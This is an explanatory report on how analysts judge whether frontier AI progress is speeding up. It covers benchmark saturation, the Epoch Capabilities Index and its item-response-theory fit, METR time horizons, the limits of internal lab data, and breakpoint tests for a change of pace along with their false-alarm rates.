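# Measuring whether frontier AI progress is speeding up, using public benchmarks and internal lab data

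## What it means for AI progress to speed up, and who holds the data

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A small number of companies build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Each generation does better on tests than the one before, but it is harder to tell whether improvement is getting faster. The public evidence is the test scores of models the companies have released. The companies also hold internal data, which consists of scores on private tests, scores for unreleased models, and records of how their staff work with AI.

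The question matters because AI systems now do part of the work of building AI. Better models could speed up research, which would in turn bring better models sooner. Several companies have safety policies with thresholds that trigger stricter measures, as *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes. One way to cross Anthropic's threshold for automated research is for AI to roughly double the pace of AI progress, according to the company's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Mythos Preview.

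### Benchmarks, saturation and the frontier

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a scoring rule, for comparing AI models. The tasks may be mathematics problems, exam questions or program bugs to fix, and the score is usually the share of tasks the model gets right.

A benchmark can distinguish between models only within a limited range of ability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, points out that models well below that range all score 0% and models well above it all score 100%. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score too high for it to separate them. Frontier models improve quickly, so they soon pass through the range where any one benchmark is useful. Anthropic, for example, used a set of automated research tasks to show that its models lacked certain research skills. Claude Mythos Preview, like the models just before it, beat the top human thresholds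 on those tasks, and Anthropic concluded that it could no longer use them for this purpose.

Saturation also distorts the apparent pace of progress. Because no score can pass 100%, scores flatten near the top however fast the models are improving, so a model family that scores 60%, then 90%, then 97% seems to be slowing down even if it isn't. Analysts therefore prefer a capability score, a single estimate of a model's general ability based on its results on many benchmarks. The best-known public one is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

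The capability frontier is the set of models that each had the highest capability score when they were released. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) counts a model only if it beat every earlier release. In Epoch AI's list of ECI scores, Claude Fable 5 joined the frontier in June 2026 with 162.5, so Claude Opus 5, released in July with 161.6, did not. The rule keeps small, cheap models from dragging the trend down. For example, GPT-5.4 Nano, from March 2026, scored below the full GPT-5 from August 2025, but this has no bearing on how fast the best models are improving.

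METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, created a different measure called the time horizon, which expresses a model's ability in hours. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI model several times on each task and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success. For GPT-5 it was about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

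That figure measures how hard the tasks are, and models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. It also doesn't mean that GPT-5 had an even chance on every task of that length. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), estimated that the time horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

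### Level, rate and acceleration

The level is the capability score at a given date. The rate is how much the level changes per year. Acceleration is a change in the rate.

Suppose the best score in the world is 100, then 110 a year later and 120 a year after that. The level rises at a constant rate of 10 points a year, so there is no acceleration. If the scores are 100, 110 and 125, the rate increases from 10 points a year to 15. The slope ratio is the later rate divided by the earlier one, here 1.5, and any ratio above 1 means growth has sped up. Measuring a level takes one score, measuring a rate takes two, and detecting acceleration takes at least three.

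A new record measures the level at one point, so it doesn't show whether the pace has changed. In the first series, the last score of 120 is a record even though the pace stayed the same. A last score of 115 would also have been a record, but the pace would have halved. Companies can also set more records without faster progress by releasing models more often, for example two models that each gain five points instead of one that gains ten.

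In the public scores, Epoch AI lists thirteen record-setting models between September 2024 and June 2026, all of them reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The frontier over that period advanced along a straight line of 14 points a year, against 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The pace was higher than before, but it did not rise further as the records continued. Single steps along the line varied too much to give a sensible estimate of how fast the field was moving. GPT-5 Pro, in October 2025, beat GPT-5 by 0.3 points after two months, a rate of less than 2 points a year. Six weeks later, Gemini 3 Pro added 2.8 points, a rate of about 24 a year.

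Measurement error affects an estimate of acceleration much more than an estimate of level. If the last score in the earlier series of 100, 110, 125 is uncertain by five points either way, the error in the level is only 4%. But the second year's gain could be anywhere from 10 to 20 points, so the slope ratio could be anywhere from 1 (no acceleration) to 2 (a doubling of the pace). Real scores are not much more precise. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8.

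Whether progress has accelerated also depends on the scale. A time horizon that goes from one hour to two, then four, then eight at equal intervals accelerates when measured in hours but grows at a constant rate when measured in doublings. Analysts generally count doublings, so by acceleration they mean a shorter doubling time. This treats every doubling as an equally large step, which may be wrong. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI, while beyond that range difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model's horizon could grow quickly between 2 and 30 minutes without any unusual growth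 in ability.

### Who can see what

The evidence on the pace of progress comes in five main kinds.

| Kind of evidence | Who can see it | What it can show that the others cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Public scores of released models | Anyone | How companies compare, over several years, in figures that outsiders can recompute |
| Private benchmarks | The lab, and any evaluators it admits | Ability on tests that outsiders have never seen, including tests close to the lab's own work |
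| Scores of unreleased models | The lab, and any evaluators it admits | Where the frontier is now, before the public meets the model |
| Usage and output records | The lab, which may publish totals | How much AI staff use in real research, and how much work comes out |
| Staff surveys | The lab, which may publish averages | What researchers think AI adds to their work, and where it still fails them |

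The last four rows are internal data, which a lab holds and does not publish in full. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) says outsiders could still estimate some internal figures from public sources, such as how many researchers a company has and how it divides its computing power. Surveys and records of how researchers spend their time need the company's cooperation. Because some of these figures are commercially sensitive, the paper suggests that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals.

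Outside evaluators sometimes see much more of a lab's data than the public does. METR staff worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power for training, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Evaluators need the data on headcount and computing power because a lab that hires more people or buys more chips may speed up for that reason alone, without any added contribution from AI.

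The five kinds also differ a lot in quality. A survey takes little effort and can cover things that no benchmark tests, but Anthropic's survey on the strengths and limits of Claude Mythos Preview had 18 participants, one of whom thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and judged that the staff survey cited there was little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its size and how Anthropic had framed the questions.

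### Why analysts combine the two

Outsiders can check public data. METR publishes its analysis code and raw results, and in November 2026 the blogger ErnestScribbler used them in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to redo the time-horizon calculation with more realistic assumptions about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Multiplying every horizon by the same number doesn't change the doubling time, so outsiders know the growth rate better than they know the horizons themselves. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, and ErnestScribbler had to ask METR for the data to test this.

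Public data arrive late, though. Anthropic says its staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. The company announced the model on 7 April, and METR added an early version to its public chart on 8 May. By then, Anthropic could have been using the model in its research for more than ten weeks. Some models take longer to appear on the chart because METR does not have the capacity to test every release.

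Public tests are also becoming too easy for frontier models. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, but Cotra (2026) pointed out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR's task suite was nearly saturated and that the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. An interval that wide barely helps show whether the pace has changed. METR has since warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on that suite. In November 2026, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

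Internal data make up for some of this because they are available earlier and can be closer to the work in question. Public benchmarks mostly test software engineering, as Chan and colleagues note, and cover little of the rest of research, such as deciding which ideas are worth testing. Usage records and surveys can cover those parts of the job. Private benchmarks can still saturate, however. Most of the benchmarks in Anthropic's own collection, which is largely internal, were too easy for Claude Mythos Preview.

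The public, however, cannot inspect any of this internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. According to Globaia's summary, METR's estimate was higher than the one Anthropic had published, mainly because it covered newer models that were still unreleased. Readers therefore cannot check the scores that raised the estimate.

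Analysts who want to measure acceleration have another reason to use both kinds of data, because they need to compare an old rate of progress with a new one. Public scores go back years and include every major developer, which makes them a good source for the old rate. The new rate depends on the last few months, for which the labs have the best data. Since April 2026, Anthropic has combined public and internal data on one scale, in its own version of the ECI. The scores from the two sources have to be comparable, or a change of tests can look like acceleration. If the first two scores in the series 100, 110, 125 came from public tests and the third came from private tests that gave scores five points too high, the true series would be 100, 110, 120, which shows no acceleration.

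## How many benchmarks are combined into one capability score

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models from educational testing that estimate the ability of test takers and the difficulty of tests on one scale, so examiners can compare students who sat different exams. AI models are hard to compare for the same reason. New benchmarks replace saturated ones, so a model from 2023 and a model from 2026 may have few tests in common. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) adapts IRT to this case. Researchers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind did the work, with funding from Google DeepMind. Epoch AI uses a version of the method for its public index.

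### The formula

The method gives each AI model one number, its capability C. Each benchmark gets two numbers, a difficulty D and a slope α. Together they predict the score of model m on benchmark b:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

σ is the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. When a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the term in brackets is zero and the predicted score is 50%. The prediction levels off near 100% when capability is far above difficulty, and near 0% when it is far below.

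The slope controls how quickly the score rises in between, and it reflects how much the tasks vary in difficulty. If all the tasks are about equally hard, a model that can do one of them can soon do the rest, so the slope is steep. A mixture of easy and hard tasks gives a shallow slope.

Ho and colleagues estimated GPT-5's capability at 2.65. On a hypothetical benchmark with difficulty 2.0 and slope 2, the difference between capability and difficulty is 0.65, the slope doubles it to 1.3, and σ(1.3) is about 0.79, so the predicted score is 79%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a capability of 1.81, would get about 41% on the same benchmark. If the slope were 1, the predictions would be 66% and 45%, and the benchmark would separate the models less clearly.

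The formula does not include release dates or information about computing power, so it does not assume that the estimated capabilities rise steadily over time or start to rise faster.

### Fitting the numbers to the scores

Analysts can't observe capability, difficulty or slope directly, so they have to estimate them from the scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 possible. They excluded models with results on three or fewer benchmarks and systems built specifically for a single test. Some scores came from Epoch AI's own tests, which used the same set-up for each model, and the rest came from outside sources, where the set-up often varied.

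The fitting program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It then adjusts them all together to make the predicted scores as close as possible to the observed ones, by minimising the sum of the squared errors. This is a least-squares fit. The program also adds a small penalty for large values, known as regularization. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* writes out the quantity to minimise, as the public index used it until 2026:

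Σ (predicted − observed)² + 0.1 / (M + 2B − 2) × (Σ α_b² + Σ D_b² + Σ C_m²)

M is the number of models and B is the number of benchmarks. The penalty has little effect where there are plenty of scores, but it helps where the scores don't determine a value. For example, if a model got 100% on every test it took, raising its estimated capability would always reduce the squared error, and the penalty keeps the estimate finite.

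The term M + 2B − 2 is the number of parameters the fit has to estimate. For 179 models and 38 benchmarks it comes to 253, so there are about five scores per parameter. The −2 is there because the scores cannot determine the scale's zero or unit. If you add 100 to every capability and every difficulty, the differences between them stay the same, and so do all the predictions. The predictions also stay the same if you double every capability and difficulty and halve every slope. In the example, this doubling would give the model a capability of 5.3 and the benchmark a difficulty of 4.0 and a slope of 1, and the predicted score would still be 79%.

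Ho and colleagues therefore fixed the values for one benchmark, WinoGrande, a common-sense reasoning test from 2019. They set its difficulty to 0, which defines the scale's zero point, and its slope to 1, which defines the unit. A model with capability 1 should then score 73% on WinoGrande. Another benchmark would have worked equally well.

### Comparing models that share no benchmark

Suppose an old model A has a score only on test X, a new model B has a score only on test Y, and a third model L has scores on both. Let X have difficulty 0 and both tests have slope 1.

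1. A scores 50% on X, so its capability is 0.
2. L scores 88% on X. Since σ(2) is 0.88, L has capability 2.
3. L scores only 27% on Y. Since σ(−1) is 0.27, Y must be one unit harder than L is capable, which gives it a difficulty of 3.
4. B scores 73% on Y. Since σ(1) is 0.73, B has capability 4.

B is therefore four units above A, although the two never took the same test. This result depends heavily on L. If L's developer had trained it on problems like those in Y and it had scored 50% there, Y would seem to have difficulty 2, and B's capability would come out as 3. A misleading score from the linking model shifts the estimated capability of every model on the far side of the link. In practice, one linking model is not enough, because Y's slope is also unknown and estimating it takes at least two models of different ability. The real fit uses many links at once, which is why Ho and colleagues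 required several benchmarks per model.

### How well the fit predicts

R² is a common measure of how accurate predictions are. It is 1 if they are perfect and 0 if they are no better than guessing the average each time. The formula reproduced the scores with an average R² of 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 0.81 for those with more than 40.

As a harder check, Ho and colleagues tested whether the capability score predicts METR's time horizons, which were not among the 38 benchmarks used to fit it. They took about 60% of the models with a time horizon, fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the horizon, and tested the line on the other 40%. The combined score predicted time horizons better than a typical single benchmark did, with an R² of 0.85 compared with a median of 0.62 across the 18 benchmarks that had enough data for the same test. FrontierMath,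 a set of very hard mathematics problems, reached 0.97, but on only about ten models, and a high R² is easy to get with so few.

The fitted line gives a conversion, with the horizon in minutes:

time horizon = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

The formula gives about 181 minutes for GPT-5, a third more than the 137 minutes METR measured. It can be this far off for one model and still have a high R² because it covers a hundredfold range, from 1.40 minutes for Claude 2.0 up to GPT-5.

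### The public index today

Epoch AI stretches and shifts the raw capability scores so that two anchor models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and GPT-5 (August 2025), score 130 and 150 respectively. They were 0.84 units apart on the scale of Ho and colleagues, so one of those units equals roughly 24 points on the public index. The index has no maximum. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

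By September 2026 the index covered 264 models, and Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists the 59 benchmarks it uses. Epoch AI runs 13 of them itself, takes results for 32 from outside leaderboards, and relies on developers' reported scores for the other 14, which are mostly older tests. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may leave out unflattering results, whereas results from its own tests and the independent leaderboards appear whatever the outcome. The least reliable scores are therefore mostly for older models, and would mainly affect the old rate in a comparison of old and new rates of progress.

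Before fitting, Epoch AI adjusts the scores in three ways:

- It subtracts the effect of guessing. On a test with four options per question, random answers get 25%, so 25% becomes 0 and 62.5% becomes 50%.
- It corrects for faulty questions where it knows how many there are. The first version of FrontierMath had errors in 43% of the problems in its three lower tiers, so Epoch AI treats 57% as a full score.
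- For each model and benchmark it keeps only the best result across settings, such as how long the model may reason.

Slopes differ between benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21. A model must gain about 35 points on the index to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. The same jump in score can therefore reflect a small or a large gain in capability, depending on the benchmark.

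In 2026 Epoch AI replaced the least-squares fit with a Bayesian one, which produces a range of plausible values for each number instead of a single best value. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) gives better-justified uncertainty estimates as one reason. The formula is the same, but the new fit also estimates how noisy each benchmark is and gives noisier ones less weight. Each published score is the average of the plausible values, with an interval that contains 90% of them. To enter the index, a model now needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90%, the range in which scores are most informative about ability.

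The two anchor models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, have no error bars because Epoch AI sets their scores by definition. Every other model's error bars show the uncertainty in its position relative to those two. The data on the anchors are no more certain than the data on other models, and any error in them shows up as uncertainty about the other models' scores.

Perfect scores cause a different problem because, under the formula, only a model of infinite capability would be expected to get exactly 100%. Epoch AI therefore counts them as 99.9%. Tim H objected in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (November 2026) that the results depend on this choice. They might, because a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI, taken alone, would put a model about 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while a score of 99% would put it only about 22 points above. A model's other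 scores limit the effect, but perfect scores are most common among the best models, which determine the latest rate of progress.

A model's score can also change when the data behind the index change. Epoch AI gave OpenAI's o3 about 144 points in an early version with 147 models and 39 benchmarks, and 147 points in a list from summer 2026. In the meantime, it had added benchmarks and stopped scoring each reasoning setting separately. GPT-5 stayed at 150 by definition, so the gap between the two models fell from almost 6 points to 3. They came out less than four months apart, and the pace of progress calculated from them alone would have fallen by about half. A trend through many models is steadier, but an analyst should still take all the scores from a single version of the index.

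### One number for many abilities

The formula assumes that a single number can describe a model's ability. Ho and colleagues say that this is not true and that they assumed it for simplicity. As a result, the formula mispredicts some scores. On SWE-bench Verified, where models fix real software bugs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, where models identify where a photograph was taken, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better.

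Greg Burnham found a pattern behind such errors in 2025, in an analysis that Ho and colleagues describe. Using nearly the same data, he found that two underlying dimensions account for most of the differences in benchmark scores. The first was roughly the general capability score. The second, which he named "Claudiness", was strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics, a profile common among Claude models.

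Epoch AI now publishes separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. For the first two, it keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimates the models' capabilities using only the benchmarks in that field. A model that leads another on the general index can trail it in a single field. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index but trails it by 164 to 167 in software engineering. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, those gaps equal a lead of about seven weeks and a lag of about eleven weeks.

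The main risk in measuring the pace of progress is a change in the mix of tests. If most new benchmarks test coding, models that are good at coding will rise on the index even if they have improved at nothing else. The separate scores for each field can't show the size of this effect, because Epoch AI scales them all to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. They can show a sudden jump in one field, but not whether coding has improved faster than mathematics over several years.

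A single score summarises capability fairly well because models that are good at one benchmark are usually good at the others. Without that correlation, the fit would not reach an R² of 0.8 on the best-covered tests. Over a year or two, the frontier score rises by much more than the few points by which the top models change places, but over a few months, differences due to specialisation can be as large as the progress itself.

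### Averages, double counting and new tests

Standard IRT uses the result on each question, but Ho and colleagues used only the average score on each benchmark because many developers publish nothing more detailed. MMLU, a broad exam with about 16,000 questions, becomes one number per model. Two models that both score 60% look identical on this benchmark, even if one solved the easy questions and the other solved a random selection.

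Using averages also affects the weights. If a benchmark is split into two halves of similar difficulty, the fit treats them as two tests and gives the same questions double the weight. The current index contains several families of related tests. FrontierMath's hardest tier is separate from the other three, and ARC-AGI and OSWorld, a test of computer use, each appear in two versions. The newer or harder part measures a higher range of ability, so these splits aren't arbitrary, but they make the number of tests per subject depend partly on how benchmark designers grouped their questions.

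New benchmarks introduce another error. Ho and colleagues think their difficulty estimates for the hardest tests are probably too high, because few models have done well on them yet. Most of the scores lie on the flat bottom of the S-curve, where they give little information about difficulty. If the best model has a capability of 2.65 and scores 2% on a new test, the test's difficulty would be about 4.6 with a slope of 2, but about 3.6 with a slope of 4. If all the other models score close to zero, both slopes fit the data almost equally well.

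The first model to do well on a new and poorly measured test may get too much credit for it until results from other models correct the estimate. This matters for measuring acceleration because the latest frontier models' scores depend most on such tests.

### Does capability have a natural unit?

A more basic objection is that "general capability" has no unit. A benchmark can rank models, but a ranking doesn't show how much better one model is than another, which we would need to know to tell whether progress is speeding up.

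In this method, the distances between models' scores come from the sigmoid. On a benchmark with slope 1, going from 27% to 50% counts as one unit, and so does going from 88% to 95%. The method applies this rule to every benchmark, but no measurement shows that the two steps are equal gains in ability. A different S-shaped curve could rank the models in nearly the same order with different gaps between them.

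A straight line on one scale can be a curve on another. For example, time horizons that grow in a straight line when counted in doublings grow along a curve when counted in hours. The table shows a hypothetical frontier that gains exactly 10 index points a year, measured on three scales. The first is the index itself. The second converts the points to time horizons, which double every 5 points. The third takes the square root of the number of points above 130. All three scales rank the models in the same order.

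| Year | Index points | Time horizon in minutes | Square root of points above 130 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 140 | 40 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 150 | 160 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 160 | 640 | 5.5 |
| Last year's gain divided by the gain before | 1 | 4 | 0.8 |

The same history shows steady progress on the first scale, rapid acceleration on the second and a slowdown on the third.

Calculus gives the general rule. Let C be the capability at time t, and let a new scale be S = f(C), where f is any increasing function. Then

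S″ = f″(C) × (C′)² + f′(C) × C″

where each dash marks a rate of change. The second term is the acceleration already present in C, and the first comes purely from the bend in the new scale. If f is a straight line, f″ is zero and the first term disappears. Epoch AI's choice of 130 and 150 for its anchors is a straight-line change of this kind, so it cannot affect the slope ratio. Any curved change of scale can.

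Epoch AI replies that the index is linear, so in theory a 10-point gain should be equally impressive from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150. It adds that the slope of a trend has no absolute meaning, but a change in the slope does indicate faster or slower progress. This follows if the sigmoid is the right curve for all benchmarks, which is the assumption in dispute.

A second reply is to measure gains in familiar steps. GPT-4's capability score is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65, so the step between them is about one unit. OpenAI's o1-mini, at 2.16, is roughly halfway between them. Many people have used these models and have some sense of the difference. Ho and colleagues accept that such impressions are vague, and that nobody can say which tasks a model two such steps beyond GPT-5 could do.

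Epoch AI also translates index scores back into results on three mathematics benchmarks of very different difficulty. GPT-4, which scores about 126 on the index, got 92% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, but 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, which resembles a competition for strong high-school students. GPT-5, which scores 150, got 87% on OTIS Mock AIME and 25% on FrontierMath. These results show what a score on the index means in practice, but they don't show that every 10-point gain is an equal improvement in capability.

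Time horizons seem more meaningful because they are measured in minutes, a real unit. One doubling of the time horizon corresponded to about 5 points on the index when Epoch AI launched it, and to 4.5 points in the conversion by Ho and colleagues. Steady growth on the index therefore matches steady doubling of the horizon. But the match is with the logarithm of the horizon, so it can't show whether capability is better measured in doublings or hours. METR's time horizons have since become one of the 59 benchmarks in the index. A comparison today would therefore be slightly circular, but the R² of 0.85 from 2025 is unaffected.

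The objection is weaker against a sudden change of pace. A smooth change of scale would bend the trend line gradually. The scale could produce a sharp corner only if it bent sharply at the score the frontier had reached on that date. Comparing companies at different levels can test this. If the scale were at fault, each company's trend line would bend when it reached that score, at different times, whereas a real change across the industry would bend them all at about the same time.

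New benchmarks complicate this test because many can come out at once and affect every company at the same time. About half of the benchmarks that Ho and colleagues used came out in June 2024 or later, and many of them test coding, mathematics and multi-step reasoning. Reasoning models, which are especially good at such tasks, first appeared in September 2024. The new benchmarks could therefore account for part of any faster growth in the index since then.

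## How a change of pace is detected in public scores

Once every model has a capability score and a release date, analysts can check whether the pace of improvement has changed. They usually fit two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, the date when the pace may have changed, and compare their slopes. Ho and colleagues applied this method to their capability scores in 2025, and Epoch AI then applied it to the public index.

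### Fitting two joined lines

Epoch AI started from 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, and took these steps:

1. Select the frontier models, of which there were 17.
2. Pick a candidate date for the breakpoint and fit two straight lines that meet there, by least squares.
3. Repeat this for 5,000 candidate dates and keep the date with the smallest total squared error.
4. Divide the slope after the breakpoint by the slope before it, which gives the slope ratio.

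Ho and colleagues count an acceleration as detected only if the slope ratio is above a threshold, which they set at 2, a doubling of the pace.

The two joined lines fit into one formula, where t is the date in years and k is the breakpoint:

score = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − k)

Before the breakpoint, the last term is zero, so the slope is b. After it, the slope is b + c, and the slope ratio, the later slope divided by the earlier one, is (b + c) / b. Epoch AI found a breakpoint on 8 April 2024, with b at 8.34 index points a year and c at 7.12, which gives a later slope of 15.46 points a year and a ratio of 1.85. Because the last term starts from zero at the breakpoint, the two lines always meet there, and the formula cannot represent a sudden jump in level.

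The candidate dates leave out roughly the first and last tenth of the record. This is sensible, because a line through only one or two models could have almost any slope, but it prevents the method from finding a break in the most recent months.

Two joined lines always fit at least as well as one, so a better fit alone is weak evidence that the pace changed. Epoch AI therefore compared the two models using AIC and BIC, standard measures that penalise each extra parameter. Lower values are better. The single line has two parameters and the joined pair has four. AIC fell from 48.8 for one line to 43.6 for two, and BIC fell from 50.4 to 47.0. Epoch AI translates these differences into ratios of 13.5 to 1 and 5.7 to 1 in favour of two lines. Both ratios are probably too high, because the calculation counts the breakpoint as one ordinary parameter, and searching 5,000 dates for it gives the fit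 more freedom than one such parameter would.

Epoch AI also checked how much the result depends on individual models. It resampled the frontier models to create 2,000 data sets of the original size, with some models repeated and others left out. Two lines scored better than one on AIC in 90% of these data sets and on BIC in about 80%. A similar resampling gave 90% intervals of 1.3 to 3.1 for the slope ratio and March 2023 to August 2024 for the breakpoint. This is fairly good evidence that progress sped up, but the size of the speed-up is very uncertain.

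### How often the method raises a false alarm

Ho and colleagues tested their method on artificial data, where they knew whether the pace had changed. They simulated models whose true capability rose at a constant rate until a chosen date and at a multiple of that rate afterwards, along with benchmarks whose difficulty rose steadily throughout. Their example has 600 models over ten years and 30 benchmarks. They score each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks and discard scores near 0% or 100%. The method must estimate the models' capabilities from the remaining scores before it can look for a change of pace.

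With a moderate amount of noise, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months if all models sped up. Noise affected detection time the most, and raising it from half to four times the baseline level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models sped up than when only a quarter of them did. The size of the acceleration made little difference, and the method detected a fourfold speed-up only slightly sooner than a twofold or an eightfold one.

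In runs without any acceleration, the method still reported one in 38% of cases on average, and in 14% to 54% of cases depending on the noise and the length of the record. Ho and colleagues describe their approach as ad hoc and recommend using it alongside other evidence to flag possible accelerations that deserve a closer look.

Bayes' rule shows how much an alarm is worth. Assume that 10% of periods contain a real acceleration and that the method catches 90% of those. Neither number comes from data. Out of 100 periods, 10 then contain an acceleration and 9 of them set off an alarm. Of the other 90 periods, 38% also set off an alarm, which is about 34. Only 9 of the 43 alarms are right:

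P(acceleration | alarm) = (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.38 × 0.9) ≈ 0.21

An alarm would be right 42% of the time with the lowest false-alarm rate, 14%, and 16% of the time with the highest, 54%. The assumed share of periods with an acceleration matters even more. If it were 50% instead of 10%, an alarm would be right 70% of the time. The absence of an alarm is more informative, since under the original assumptions it lowers the chance of an acceleration from 10% to about 2%.

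Detection within two to three months also looks optimistic for real data. The simulated models all lie close to a single trend, whereas many real releases are small, cheap models far below the frontier. In the three months after the breakpoint of 8 April 2024, only three models set a new record in Epoch AI's current scores: GPT-4 Turbo on 9 April, GPT-4o in May and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June. GPT-4o scored 1.2 points more than GPT-4 Turbo. Their 90% intervals, 124.2 to 130.7 for GPT-4o and 123.0 to 128.8 for GPT-4 Turbo, mostly overlap, so nobody could have detected a doubling of the pace from these scores in July 2024.

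### The acceleration of 2024

In their real data, which start in 2023, Ho and colleagues found a breakpoint in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before it and by 0.689 afterwards. The ratio of the slopes is 1.95, just below their threshold of 2 for detecting an acceleration. Missing the threshold so narrowly means little, because with an interval as wide as the one Epoch AI found, a ratio of 1.95 is not meaningfully different from one of 2.05.

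One unit is roughly 24 index points, so the two slopes are about 8 and 16 points a year, close to Epoch AI's 8.3 and 15.5. Both analyses draw on the same collection of benchmark results, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the data were independent.

The ratio depends on how far back the data go. When Ho and colleagues added models from before 2023, the ratio fell to about 1.7, with the break in mid-2024. Scores for those earlier models come from few benchmarks, and Epoch AI warns readers to be cautious about them. GPT-3.5, from March 2022, had a 90% interval of 104 to 122 points, which is about as wide as the gain from GPT-4 to o1.

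The 2024 result deserves more weight than a newly detected speedup, mainly because the faster pace has lasted. In September 2026, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to frontier reasoning and non-reasoning models, using only scores from 2023 onwards. It counted every model up to GPT-4.5, in February 2025, as non-reasoning apart from seven named exceptions such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1, and every later model as reasoning. The slope was 14 points a year for the 13 reasoning models, which covered 21 months, and 6 points a year for the 10 non-reasoning models.

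Scores through mid-August 2026 fit a constant pace since September 2024. Claude Fable 5, the last model on the reasoning line, was half a point above the line in June. No model on Epoch AI's list had beaten Fable 5 by mid-August, when the line had risen another 2.5 points. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, while the extended line had reached only about 168. That record was at about the upper end of Epoch AI's 90% range for a new frontier model in mid-November. About one new frontier model in 20 should score above that range even if the pace hasn't changed, so the record is a reason to watch the next few models but not yet a sign of a new trend.

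### A sharp break, a smooth curve or separate lines

Two joined lines are only one way to describe a speed-up. The pace might rise gradually, or a new kind of model might start a separate trend at a higher level. The choice of description affects forecasts. If the pace jumped from 7 to 15 points a year in one step, it should still be 15 next year, but if it rose steadily from 7 to 15 over four years and keeps rising at the same rate, it will be 17.

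In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI compared eight shapes for the trend: a single straight line, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, joined lines with a breakpoint where the data justified one, and five smooth curves that bend upwards. The steepest of these, a hyperbola, goes to infinity at a finite date.

Epoch AI chose between the curve shapes using expanding-window cross-validation. It fitted each shape to the early part of the data and measured how well the fitted curve predicted the following six months. Then it added one more observation, refitted every shape and tested again, repeating this until it reached the end of the data. This guards against choosing a flexible curve that fits past data closely but predicts badly.

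Epoch AI ran the comparison on four measures of capability:

- the public index
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon
- an index built from the individual questions of several mathematics benchmarks
- an index built from the machine-learning tasks of WeirdML V2

It also prepared the data in four ways. In one, it drew a straight line between successive records and used the value for each day, so that a burst of releases would not look like faster progress. The overall conclusions were the same each time.

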